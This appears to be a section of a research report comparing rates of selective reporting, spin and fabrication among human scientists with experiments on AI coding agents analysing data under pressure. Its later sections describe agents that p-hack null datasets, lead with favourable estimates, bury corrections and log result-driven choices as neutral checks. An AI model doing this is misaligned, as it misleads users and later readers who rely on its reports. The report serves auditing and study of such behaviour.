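Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined earlier surveys, most of them from the United States. In the seven that asked respondents whether they had ever fabricated, falsified or altered data or results, a weighted average of 1.97% said yes (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). Up to 33.7% admitted other questionable research practices, which distort findings without amounting to fabrication or falsification, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling. When asked about colleagues, an average of 14% of respondents knew of one who had fabricated, falsified or altered data, and up to 72%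 knew of other questionable practices.

Fanelli argues that the admission rates understate how common misconduct is, because scientists risk their reputations by confessing and have no reason to confess falsely. The average rate fell to 1.06% when questions used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", and scientists admitted more readily to modifying results to improve the outcome than to reporting results they knew to be untrue. Many apparently did not think of the data they had improved as false. In one survey of postdoctoral fellows in San Francisco, 17% were willing to select or omit data to improve their results, but only 3.4% admitted to ever having modified data.

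The figures for colleagues can be too high, since several people may report the same incident. One survey avoided this by questioning only one researcher per department, and 5.2% of them had seen a case of fabrication or falsification in the previous three years. Official records give the lowest figures. According to Fanelli, the US government has confirmed fraud by about one scientist in 10,000 or one in 100,000, depending on who is counting. Scientists therefore admit to tampering with data at least 200 times as often as the authorities confirm it.

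A survey of psychologists at major US universities, published in 2012, gave some respondents an incentive to answer truthfully. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* describes it as the first to measure how many researchers had used specific questionable practices at least once in their careers. The survey team emailed 5,964 psychologists, promising a donation to charity for each response, and 2,155 responded. For one group, the size of the donation depended on a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum, which favours answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. The team did not explain the formula but told this group that truthful answers would earn more for the charity.

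Respondents also guessed what share of other psychologists had used each practice (G) and what share of those would admit it (C). Together with the admission rate (A), these guesses give three estimates of the true share: A, G, and A divided by C. The team took the geometric mean of the three, ∛(A × G × A/C). The last column of the table shows the result for the group with the incentive.

| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with it | Combined estimate |
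|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% | 78% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38.2% | 43.4% | 62% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | 54% |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% | 42% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 9% |

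The combined estimates are less trustworthy than the admissions because they rely on guesses about other people. If psychologists think too badly of their colleagues, the estimates will be too high. The 9% estimate for falsification comes mostly from these guesses, since only 1.7% admitted to it.

The incentive made little difference for selective reporting. Those who admitted to reporting only the studies that worked tended to defend the practice, rating it 1.66 on average on a scale from 0 (indefensible) to 2 (defensible). People have little reason to hide something they consider acceptable, so they probably hide selective reporting less than falsification. Some answers may even overstate the problem. A psychologist who cut a dull measure to save space would truthfully admit to leaving out an outcome measure, even though the result didn't influence the decision. Such overstatement is less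 likely for the items about studies that "worked" and about excluded data, because both link the omission to the results.

None of these percentages is a share of papers. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices* recounts Fiedler and Schwarz's objection that someone who admits to a practice may have used it once or many times. In a smaller survey by the same team, 133 people at a conference could say how often they had used each practice, and 64% of the admissions were "once or twice", 26% "occasionally" and 10% "frequently". For *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries, and found that most had been involved in questionable practices but did not use them systematically.

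### Shorter periods and safer questions

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers of every field and rank in the Netherlands about only the previous three years. The 6,813 who completed the questionnaire rated how often they had engaged in each of 11 questionable practices, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The team counted 5 or higher as frequent use.

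Among researchers to whom the question applied, 17.5% said they frequently failed to submit valid negative studies for publication, and 17.0% said they frequently wrote too little about flaws and limitations. Only 4.0% said they frequently drew conclusions without enough support, but this figure is hard to trust because researchers who overclaim may believe their own conclusions. About half of the respondents (51.3%) frequently used at least one of the 11 practices, though the list also includes problems other than selective reporting, such as poor supervision and inadequate notes.

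For fabrication and falsification, the team used randomised response, a technique that hides each person's answer behind chance. In the simple version that Fanelli describes, respondents toss a coin. Those who get heads tick "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means. If a share π of the respondents have falsified data, the expected share of "yes" answers is

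λ = ½ + ½π, and therefore π = 2λ − 1.

If 52% tick "yes", for example, the estimate is 4%.

With this kind of protection, 4.3% of the Dutch respondents had fabricated data in the past three years, 4.2% had falsified research and 8.3% had done at least one. These rates are well above Fanelli's average, despite the shorter period. But the technique adds noise. The 95% confidence interval for fabrication is 2.9% to 5.7%. Asking the same number of people directly would have given a margin of about half a percentage point either way.

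The Dutch survey's estimate could be too high or too low. The response rate was 21% at the eight institutions where the team could calculate it, and nobody knows whether non-respondents behave better or worse than respondents. The cut-off at 5 also leaves out occasional cases, since a researcher who left one negative study unpublished in three years might reasonably answer 2.

Other national surveys differ so much that method must explain a good part of the gap. Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021), in *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, put self-reported fabrication, falsification and plagiarism at 0.2% to 0.3% among 7,291 respondents. Dutch researchers are unlikely to be more than ten times as dishonest as Norwegian ones. At the other extreme, *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity* reports that about 91% of researchers in Portugal had used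 at least one of 12 questionable practices. But the most common were crediting authors who had contributed too little, citing papers without consulting the primary source and skimping on the literature review, none of which hides a result.

The questionnaire in *Researchers on research integrity* introduced the practices it asked about as "less than ideal" and possibly unintentional, which probably made them easier to admit. A 2021 meta-analysis, which added a decade of newer surveys to the older ones, estimated that 12.5% of researchers had engaged in questionable practices and 2.9% in fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The 12.5% is an average over surveys that asked about different conduct in different words, so it is a poor guide to how common any one practice is.

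### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the plans and results of its trials, including failed ones. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these files to check whether and how medical journals reported 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

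| FDA's judgement of the trial | Appeared in a journal as positive | Appeared as not positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have counted 48 positive results out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%. Of the 36 disappointing trials, only three were published in a form that made the disappointment clear. Another 22 were not published, and 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result. Unlike the count of unpublished trials, the figure of 11 depends on how Turner and colleagues interpreted the articles.

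The missing trials made the drugs look more effective than they were. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the data, found that every drug had a smaller effect in the FDA's files than in the journals. The difference ranged from 10% for fluoxetine to 41% for nefazodone. None of fluoxetine's trials had unpublished results, so the journal articles must have presented some of them more favourably than the FDA's reviews did, for example by choosing a different analysis.

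Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had withheld the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. The results also come from one class of drugs with large sales at stake. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined newer antidepressants in an update with the same title and concluded that the bias had diminished but persisted.

### Experiments that nobody wrote up

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. It is usually hard to measure because nobody has a list of the unpublished studies. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, found such a list at Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. The list let them see at what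 stage the unpublished studies dropped out.

The list held 221 studies, and about half had been published. Roughly 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with roughly 20% of those with null results. At these rates, if a field ran equal numbers of each, three-quarters of its published studies would report strong results.

Researchers abandoned most of their null results before any journal could reject them, so editors were not the main cause of the bias. Strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up at all. The researchers could not easily blame weak experiments, because the programme required enough participants for adequate statistical power. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that these studies are not a random sample of social science, but doubt that the bias is milder elsewhere.

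Even published studies can be reported incompletely. *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists* cites a comparison by Franco and colleagues of registered psychology studies with the resulting papers, most of which left out some of the experimental conditions or outcome measures. Most respondents in the survey of US psychologists likewise admitted to omitting measures.

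### Outcomes that changed between plan and paper

Ethics committees keep the protocols of the medical trials they approve, and each protocol lists the outcomes the researchers plan to measure. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials with the published articles. Committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark had approved the trials in 1994–95. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the main measure that a trial sets out to test.

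Some of these changes may have had good reasons, such as a measurement that proved impractical, but practical difficulties would not explain why articles were more likely to report significant results fully. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for nonsignificant ones when the outcome concerned benefits, and 4.7 times as high when it concerned harms. If articles fully reported half of the nonsignificant results on benefits, for example, an odds ratio of 2.4 would mean that they fully reported 71% of the significant ones.

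Chan and colleagues also asked the trials' authors whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although the documents showed otherwise. Some may have forgotten, and others may not have thought the outcomes worth counting. A survey alone would have missed all 42, which is a reason to treat survey rates for omissions as minimums.

Selective reporting does not seem to require commercial pressure. Chan, Krleža-Jerić and colleagues (2004), in *Outcome reporting bias in randomized trials*, compared protocols with publications for trials funded by the Canadian government's health research agency, all of which had passed rigorous peer review. Primary outcomes differed between the two in 40% of the trials.

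### Spin in trials that missed their target

In the worked example about deception tests, the spun write-up reported the disappointing numbers but described them favorably. Medical authors do this too. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 published trials that had found no significant difference in their primary outcome. They looked for writing that, whatever the motive, presented the treatment as beneficial anyway or distracted readers from the main result, for instance by dwelling on a subgroup of patients who happened to improve.

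Boutron and colleagues found spin in 18% of the titles. In the abstracts, they found it in 38% of the results sections and 58% of the conclusions. In the main text, they found it in 29% of the results sections and 50% of the conclusions. Spin was more common in the conclusions, where researchers interpreted the numbers, than in the results sections, where they listed them. It was also slightly more common in abstracts than in the corresponding parts of the main text. For conclusions, the difference was 42 articles against 36.

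These rates apply only to published trials that missed their main target. They don't measure spin in successful trials, whose authors had less need of it. They also depend on readers' judgement, because whether a sentence is too positive can't be checked against a record.

### Machine learning has better lists than rates

Research agents mostly run machine-learning experiments, so the fairest comparison would be with machine-learning papers written by humans. But the best-known work on faults in these papers lists problems without measuring how common they are.

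Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023) collects reviews that found data leakage in hundreds of papers across 17 fields. Leakage occurs when a model's training draws on information it should not have, often from the test data, so the model scores better in the paper than it would in real use. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in published models for predicting civil wars, the complex models no longer did substantially better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

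The hundreds of papers with leakage don't give a base rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for fields where someone had already found the problem. Leakage is also often accidental, and it can occur even when an author reports every run. The two automated research systems that Luo and colleagues tested had a related fault. They used test results to choose which experiments to report.

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists dozens of ways to make a model look better than it is, such as cherry-picking benchmarks and tuning rival methods less than one's own. An auditor can use the list to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how common these practices are.

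The Dutch survey is a rough substitute for data on machine learning researchers. In the natural and engineering sciences, 25.3% of respondents said they frequently failed to submit valid negative studies, compared with 14.5% in the life and medical sciences. Machine learning is only a small part of the natural and engineering sciences, and its customs may differ from those of physics or civil engineering.

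### Which rates can serve as a comparison for AI agents

| Practice | Evidence | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating, falsifying or altering data | Fanelli, pooled surveys | Scientists who admit having done so at least once | 2.0% |
| Fabricating or falsifying data | Gopalakrishna and colleagues, randomised response | Researchers who did so in the past three years | 8.3% |
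| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | Survey of US psychologists | Psychologists who admit having done so at least once | 46%, or 50% with the incentive |
| Not submitting valid negative studies | Gopalakrishna and colleagues, direct question | Researchers who did so frequently in the past three years | 17.5% |
| Saying too little about flaws and limitations | Gopalakrishna and colleagues, direct question | Researchers who did so frequently in the past three years | 17.0% |
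| Leaving a null result unpublished | Franco and colleagues, list of funded experiments | Survey experiments with null results | About 80% |
| Leaving a disappointing trial unpublished or presenting it as positive | Turner and colleagues, FDA files | Antidepressant trials that the FDA did not judge positive | 92% (33 of 36) |
| Changing, adding or dropping a primary outcome | Chan and colleagues, protocols | Published medical trials | 62% in Denmark, 40% in Canada |
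| Spin in the conclusions of the abstract | Boutron and colleagues, expert reading | Published trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome | 58% |

The rates range from 2% to 92% mainly because they measure different things. Surveys count people, and a rate per person does not translate into a rate per paper. Suppose every psychologist has written 20 papers, and half of the psychologists have reported only the studies that worked. The practice affected 2.5% of all papers if each of them did so once, and 50% if they did so every time. An AI agent has no career over which to count lapses, and auditors will normally measure the share of its write-ups that mislead. If they found selective reporting in 20% of an agent's papers, they could not conclude that the agent was more honest than the psychologists, 50% of whom had reported selectively at least once.

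The high rates at the bottom of the table come mostly from studies with disappointing results. Authors have little reason to report selectively when their treatment works, and 37 of the 38 antidepressant trials that the FDA judged positive appeared in journals as positive. An agent's rate of selective reporting will likewise depend on how often its experiments fail. A fair test would give agents experiments with disappointing results and examine their write-ups.

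The most useful comparisons are the studies by Chan and Boutron and their colleagues, because both concern what authors did in a finished document. An auditor could check an agent's paper against its original plan, as Chan and colleagues did, or look for spin in the conclusions of write-ups of failed experiments. The 80% figure from Franco and colleagues is less suitable because the researchers they studied could drop a project, whereas an agent told to produce a report will usually produce one. The agent could still run many experiments and write up only the successful ones, and in that case the auditor should count the null experiments missing from the report.

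Even the best of these comparisons is biased against agents. A trial protocol lists the outcomes that researchers planned to measure, but not every analysis they tried. An agent's run record may contain all of them. If an agent planned three analyses, ran forty and reported the best three, an auditor with the full record would find 37 omissions, while an auditor with only the plan would find at most three. To compare the agent with the Danish trials, the auditor would have to ignore the run record and count only departures from the plan.

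## Experiments on how models analyse data under pressure

The rates of selective reporting among human researchers do not show what causes it. A psychologist who reported only the studies that worked may have wanted a publication, given in to a supervisor, or thought the other studies were badly designed. An experimenter cannot have her repeat the project with a different supervisor and no memory of the first attempt, but can do nearly the same with an AI agent by starting many copies on the same data and changing a sentence or two of the request.

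Most of these experiments follow the same design. The experimenter gives the agent a dataset, a description of the variables and a question, such as whether hospital mergers raise prices. The agent writes and runs its own code, then reports an answer. Some copies of the agent receive a neutral request, while others are told that the user holds a certain belief, wants a certain conclusion or needs a strong result. Since everything else stays the same, a difference between the groups' results that is too large for chance must come from the wording.

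To tell whether an answer is wrong, the experimenter needs something to compare it with. Simulated data are best for this, because the experimenter sets the true effect. With real data, experimenters usually compare the answer with a published result or with the answers of human analysts, who may be wrong too.

### How far defensible choices move the answer

Copies of the same agent often disagree even without pressure. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, test six hypotheses about trading in a large American index fund from 2015 to 2024. The copies differed substantially in what they measured. For example, some measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give different answers to what looks like one question.

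Human analysts also reach different conclusions from the same data. In one experiment, 29 teams received the same records and were asked whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they did, and the other nine did not.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated that exercise with agents and added two datasets, one from American election surveys and one from a trial of AI assistance for programmers. They fixed the quantity that the agents had to estimate, so results could not differ because one agent counted dollars and another counted shares. A second AI system then read the full transcript of each run and rejected invalid analyses. Even among the survey analyses that passed, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents had chosen different control variables,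 regression methods and ways of combining election years. Bertran and colleagues also varied the underlying model and the instructions, so the range is wider than copies of one agent given the same request would produce.

A spread like this would show readers how fragile the answer is if they saw all of it, so it is not a fault in itself. But it also gives anyone who reports a single result many to choose from.

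### The analysis and the verdict

An agent can slant its work by choosing an analysis that produces a favourable estimate, or by drawing a favourable verdict from a fair set of analyses. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish the two. The analysis covers choices such as which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which regression to run. The verdict is the conclusion, drawn from the resulting estimates, about whether the data support the hypothesis. One of their agents, for instance, planned to declare support if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant.

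Alizadeh and colleagues gave two AI agents a task from an earlier project, in which 73 human teams had used the same international survey data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Most of the teams did not conclude that the data supported it. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each did 20 independent runs with a neutral request, 20 with a request that opened by telling the agent that it believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws, and 20 with a request that told it to try various defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

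The stated belief made little difference to the results. The average effect stayed at about −0.008 standard deviations for both agents. The number of runs in which the agent declared support rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. The instruction to select made a much larger difference, but only for one agent.

| Measure | Request | Claude Code | Codex |
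|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of a run's estimates that significantly favour the hypothesis | Neutral | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| | Told to select supporting results | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| | Told to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

When the request changed, Claude Code's verdict went from nearly always negative to nearly always positive, although about three-quarters of its estimates still did not significantly support the hypothesis. The change in the request would have been hard to notice from the full table of estimates, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would have learned the opposite of what the neutral runs found. This is overclaiming, in the terms used earlier, and anyone who compared the conclusion with the table could see much of it.

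Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral request, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support. Under the instruction to select, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support. This explanation seems incomplete, given their own figures. If 18 runs declared support and at most 12 of them had no rule, then at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also declared support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral request. Stating a rule in the plan evidently did not stop the agent from declaring support, perhaps because it wrote an easier rule or ignored the one it had. Alizadeh and colleagues found clear loosening in only three runs, but the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2.

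The claim that the estimates barely moved also needs some caution. With 20 runs per group, a modest shift would be hard to detect, and Claude Code's estimates did move in the requested direction. For Codex, the share of estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's analysis, but a user hoping to confirm the hypothesis would want fewer contrary results. The instruction itself is also somewhat unclear. Alizadeh and colleagues quote it in the results section as a request to select supporting results, but in the methods section they describe it as a request to audit the published finding of no effect.

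Claude Code was doing what the user had asked. The user would know how it had reached its verdict, but a later reader who sees the conclusion without the request could be misled.

### Beliefs and instructions

Bertran and colleagues used a finer scale of pressure, with five versions of the request. The mildest three described the hypothesis as implausible, said nothing about its plausibility, or described it as plausible. The fourth asked the agent to stay within normal practice but look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the fifth openly encouraged something close to p-hacking. They tested all five on four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models) in a total of 4,946 runs.

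Between the most sceptical and most insistent versions of the request, the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Most of the rise came when the request included an instruction to look for support.

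The insistent requests also made many of the analyses invalid. The AI auditor rejected between 21% and 23% of runs under the three milder versions of the request and more than half under the two most insistent. For Sonnet 4.5, rejections rose from 5% under the neutral request to 48% under the strongest. Typical reasons were invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity and missing measures of uncertainty. Checking each analysis for validity would therefore catch some of the problems. But the wording also shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed, since a model can try twenty defensible analyses and report only the one that gives the desired result. The auditor was Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, so it may have missed some of the same errors as the analysts it was grading.

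Neither Bertran and colleagues nor Alizadeh and colleagues found that belief alone had much effect on what agents reported. Miao and colleagues had found a larger effect in an experiment where agents took on the views of a supporter or an opponent of immigration and tended to report results that matched. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reran that experiment with the same prompts. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 they got nearly the same result: 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration views reported a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration views reported a significant positive one. On the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view.

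Newer models may avoid the problem only in this version of the test, where a character with strong political opinions makes the experimenter's purpose fairly obvious. The same GPT-6-Luna behaved very differently when the request merely asked for a good finding.

### Pressure towards a known wrong answer

In the experiments on immigration, nobody knows the true effect, so a changed answer is not necessarily worse. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, avoided this problem by simulating five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. After the mergers, prices rose gradually by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and did not rise in three other departments. By the end, the average increase across all six departments was about 4.2%. A competent analysis that pooled every department and month would give about 2%, because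 it would include departments with no increase and months before the increase had built up.

Fourteen models received the data with one of three requests. One asked them to determine the effect of mergers on prices. In the other two, the user wanted to show either that mergers raised prices or that they did not. Most models did 30 runs per request, and the Gemini models did 15. Repeating the runs on a second version of the data, which relabelled the hospitals as shops, brought the total to 2,160 responses.

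The best-performing models usually inflated the estimated effect when asked to show an increase, and tended to move it towards zero when asked to show none. The shift towards zero was strongest in the most advanced models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were also among the most accurate when the request was neutral. Allen and Peterson call accuracy under neutral wording "intelligence" and stability under pressure "integrity", and conclude that more of one can come with less of the other. They suggest that a model that can find several valid analyses has more ways to reach the answer the user seems to want.

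Their measure of stability may exaggerate the trade-off. For each department, they take a model's average estimate under the neutral request (N) and under the request to show no increase (P), and calculate

compliance = (N − P) / N.

A model whose estimate drops from 8% to 2% scores 0.75, and one whose estimate does not move scores 0. But a weak model that finds no effect under neutral wording also scores as perfectly stable, because its N and P are both zero. The formula is also misleading for the three departments with no true increase. An accurate model's N will be close to zero there, so a trivial change from 0.1% to −0.1% gives a compliance of 2, far above the 0.75 for a drop from 8% to 2%. These problems don't explain away the basic result, since the leading models' overall estimates visibly fell and so did a separate score for the quality of their work. But they are a reason to doubt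 that capability itself makes a model easier to sway.

Allen and Peterson found that estimates shifted under pressure, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues found that they mostly did not. Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Alizadeh and colleagues collected every estimate an agent recorded in its results file, up to 107 in one run. Allen and Peterson took the effect stated in the final response and recorded a conclusion of "no effect" as zero. If an agent ran ten fair analyses and then led with the one that best suited the user, Allen and Peterson's method would register a shift but Alizadeh and colleagues' would not. Because Allen and Peterson's figures reflect both the analysis and the final conclusion, they can't show which of the two introduced the slant.

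### Requests for a compelling finding

The pressure in these experiments was for or against a particular claim, whereas Gunsilius and colleagues asked only for something worth reporting. They simulated a trial of an employment support programme with 2,000 participants, half of whom were randomly assigned to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and self-rated health, each measured after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any of them.

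According to the request, the team needed one compelling and defensible finding to motivate its next study. The request invited the agent to explore the data, but also to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. Each agent worked through about 100 such datasets.

| Agent | Datasets with no true effect on which it reported a significant finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
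| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

An agent with one planned test would have reported a significant finding about 5% of the time. If it had tested each of the 18 outcome measures once, and the measures were independent, it would have done so about 60% of the time. Luna reported one 98% of the time, so it must have searched more widely, which it could have done by restricting the sample or changing the regression. When Sol, Sonnet and Opus reported a significant finding, they typically counted between 300 and 400 tests in their reports. If Opus searched as widely in the other datasets, it probably had significant results and chose not to lead with them nearly half the time.

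Luna might be more likely to do this kind of search on simulated data than on real data, so Gunsilius and colleagues also took data from three published economics papers and removed any true effect. For two of the papers, they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, and for the third they invented a treatment that nobody had received. Luna reported a significant finding in 97% of these datasets.

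A promising but uncertain result can be a fair answer to a team planning its next study, provided the team can see how uncertain it is. The agents often supplied that information, but a team that read only the first paragraph of the report would usually have missed it. Sol, Sonnet and Opus nearly always reported a correction for the number of tests they had run, and Luna did so for 58% of its significant findings. But the p-value that an agent returned as its single finding was never the corrected one, and the opening of the report gave the corrected value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent. In 31% to 85% of the reports with a significant finding, the opening gave no concrete reason to doubt it.

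The high rates alone do not prove that the agents chose their analyses for the results. To test that, Gunsilius and colleagues replayed them. They drew many random subsamples from a dataset and ran the agent's original analysis on each. Then they started a fresh copy of the agent on the subsample, with the same request, to see whether it would choose the same analysis. Their measure, the selection multiplier, is

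λ = P(agent chooses the analysis, given a p-value at least as low as the original) / P(agent chooses the analysis).

If the agent picks its analysis for reasons unrelated to the result, λ is 1. In the simulated trials with no effect, Luna's median λ was 19 among the cases where the team could calculate it.

The selection was milder with real data and a narrower question. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna the data from a famous 1994 study of minimum wages at 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They specified the general method and asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the subsamples where the result was at least as significant as before, and in 7.2% of the others, for a multiplier of 1.72. Across the replays, it was between 2 and 12.6 times as likely to choose a given measure of employment when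 that measure produced the most significant result. Luna seemed to treat one measure as a default, since it still picked that measure 39% of the time when another would have given a more significant result.

Other AI models reviewed Luna's replayed analyses and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound, so a statistician checking each report separately for mistakes would rarely have noticed the selection.

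Luna's notes were also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. In another test, the request came from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead a briefing with the most compelling finding. Luna ran the same regression on six measures of support for welfare and described the later ones in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But it then reported the measure with the clearest estimate. The replays gave a multiplier of 2.42.

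Luna chose a negative estimate, meaning that countries with more immigrants showed less support for government help for the unemployed. A pro-immigration think tank presumably would not have wanted this result. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the original run 20 times, 13 runs led with the same analysis, as did 11 of 20 runs when the client opposed immigration. Luna was favouring strong results, whichever side they helped. This fits a habit of making work look successful, here by reporting a finding, rather than sycophancy in the sense of favouring the user's side.

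### Whether stronger models resist better

The results of Gunsilius and colleagues run counter to the trade-off that Allen and Peterson propose. On the datasets with no effect, each company's stronger model reported fewer false findings than its weaker one (Opus 5.5 compared with Sonnet 5.5, and Sol compared with Luna). However, two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend, and on the minimum-wage data, two stronger GPT models had multipliers of 1.79 and 1.98, slightly above Luna's.

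The same model can also behave well on one task and badly on another. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1. In its report on the full dataset, it said that it had looked at about 30 results and would not lead with the smallest p-value. It mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its replays, which raised the possibility that it was remembering the accepted analysis. But when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data and ran it again, the multiplier rose only to 1.01. On another task, the same model reported a significant finding in 74% of trials where nothing had worked, a problem that testing on the minimum-wage data alone would have missed.

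Bertran and colleagues, Alizadeh and colleagues, and Allen and Peterson all tested models that developers have since replaced, and the disappearance of the persona effect shows how quickly such results can become outdated. The tasks are also narrow, coming mostly from economics, political science and finance, where the agent analyses a fixed dataset. An agent that studies AI systems can usually generate more data if the first results are unfavourable, which gives it another way to reach a favourable one.

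### How often users apply such pressure

These experiments measure what happens after a certain request, and the experimenters decided how many agents received it. Suppose that users gave Claude Code the immigration task, and that a share s of them told it to select supporting results while the rest asked neutrally. From the rates that Alizadeh and colleagues found, the share of reports declaring the hypothesis supported would be

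0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.

If one user in twenty gave such an instruction, 14% of reports would declare support, and most of those would come from neutral requests. If half of users did, the figure would be 50%. The experiments provide the rates of declaring support with the instruction (0.9) and with a neutral request (0.1), but no estimate of s, the share of users who give the instruction.

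A survey cited by Gunsilius and colleagues found that 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents in early 2026. It shows how many people could be making such requests, but not what they ask for. The strongest of Bertran and colleagues' requests came close to telling the agent to p-hack, which few researchers would do openly. Many more have probably told an assistant that the team needs a compelling finding, without thinking of it as pressure.

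## Experiments on how models summarise research

Even when an agent analyses its data fairly, a model's one-paragraph summary of the paper can mislead a manager. Researchers can study summarising more easily than analysis because they can compare the summary with the original text.

### Three ways to overstate a finding

Suppose a study found that a training method made some language models deceive less. These invented sentences show three changes a model might make when summarising the paper.

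| Change | In the paper | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| A past result becomes a general truth | "The training reduced deception in our negotiation test." | "The training reduces deception in negotiations." |
| A limited sample disappears | "Three of the four small models we tested lied less after the training." | "Language models lie less after the training." |
| An association becomes a recommendation | "Models that had received more of this training tended to lie less." | "Developers should give their models more of this training." |

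The past tense limits a result to one occasion, while the present tense implies that it still holds. The second summary is what linguists call a generic, a statement about a category without a limiting word such as "some" or "most". Readers can take it to mean a few language models or all of them. The third doesn't address whether the training caused the difference or whether the training is worthwhile.

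All three are forms of overclaiming unless other evidence supports the broader statement. A checker who compared only the numbers would miss them.

### Summaries next to their sources

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for claims broader than those in the source. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Two researchers coded a text as generalised if it stated at least one result as a generic claim, in the present tense or as a recommendation. A third, who did not know where the summaries came from, coded 100 of the texts and largely agreed with them. The coders did not judge whether the broader claims were justified.

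Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. The table shows the results for the 100 medical abstracts and the six newest models, which Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025.

| Text | Generalised, after a plain request for a summary | Generalised, after a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
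| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
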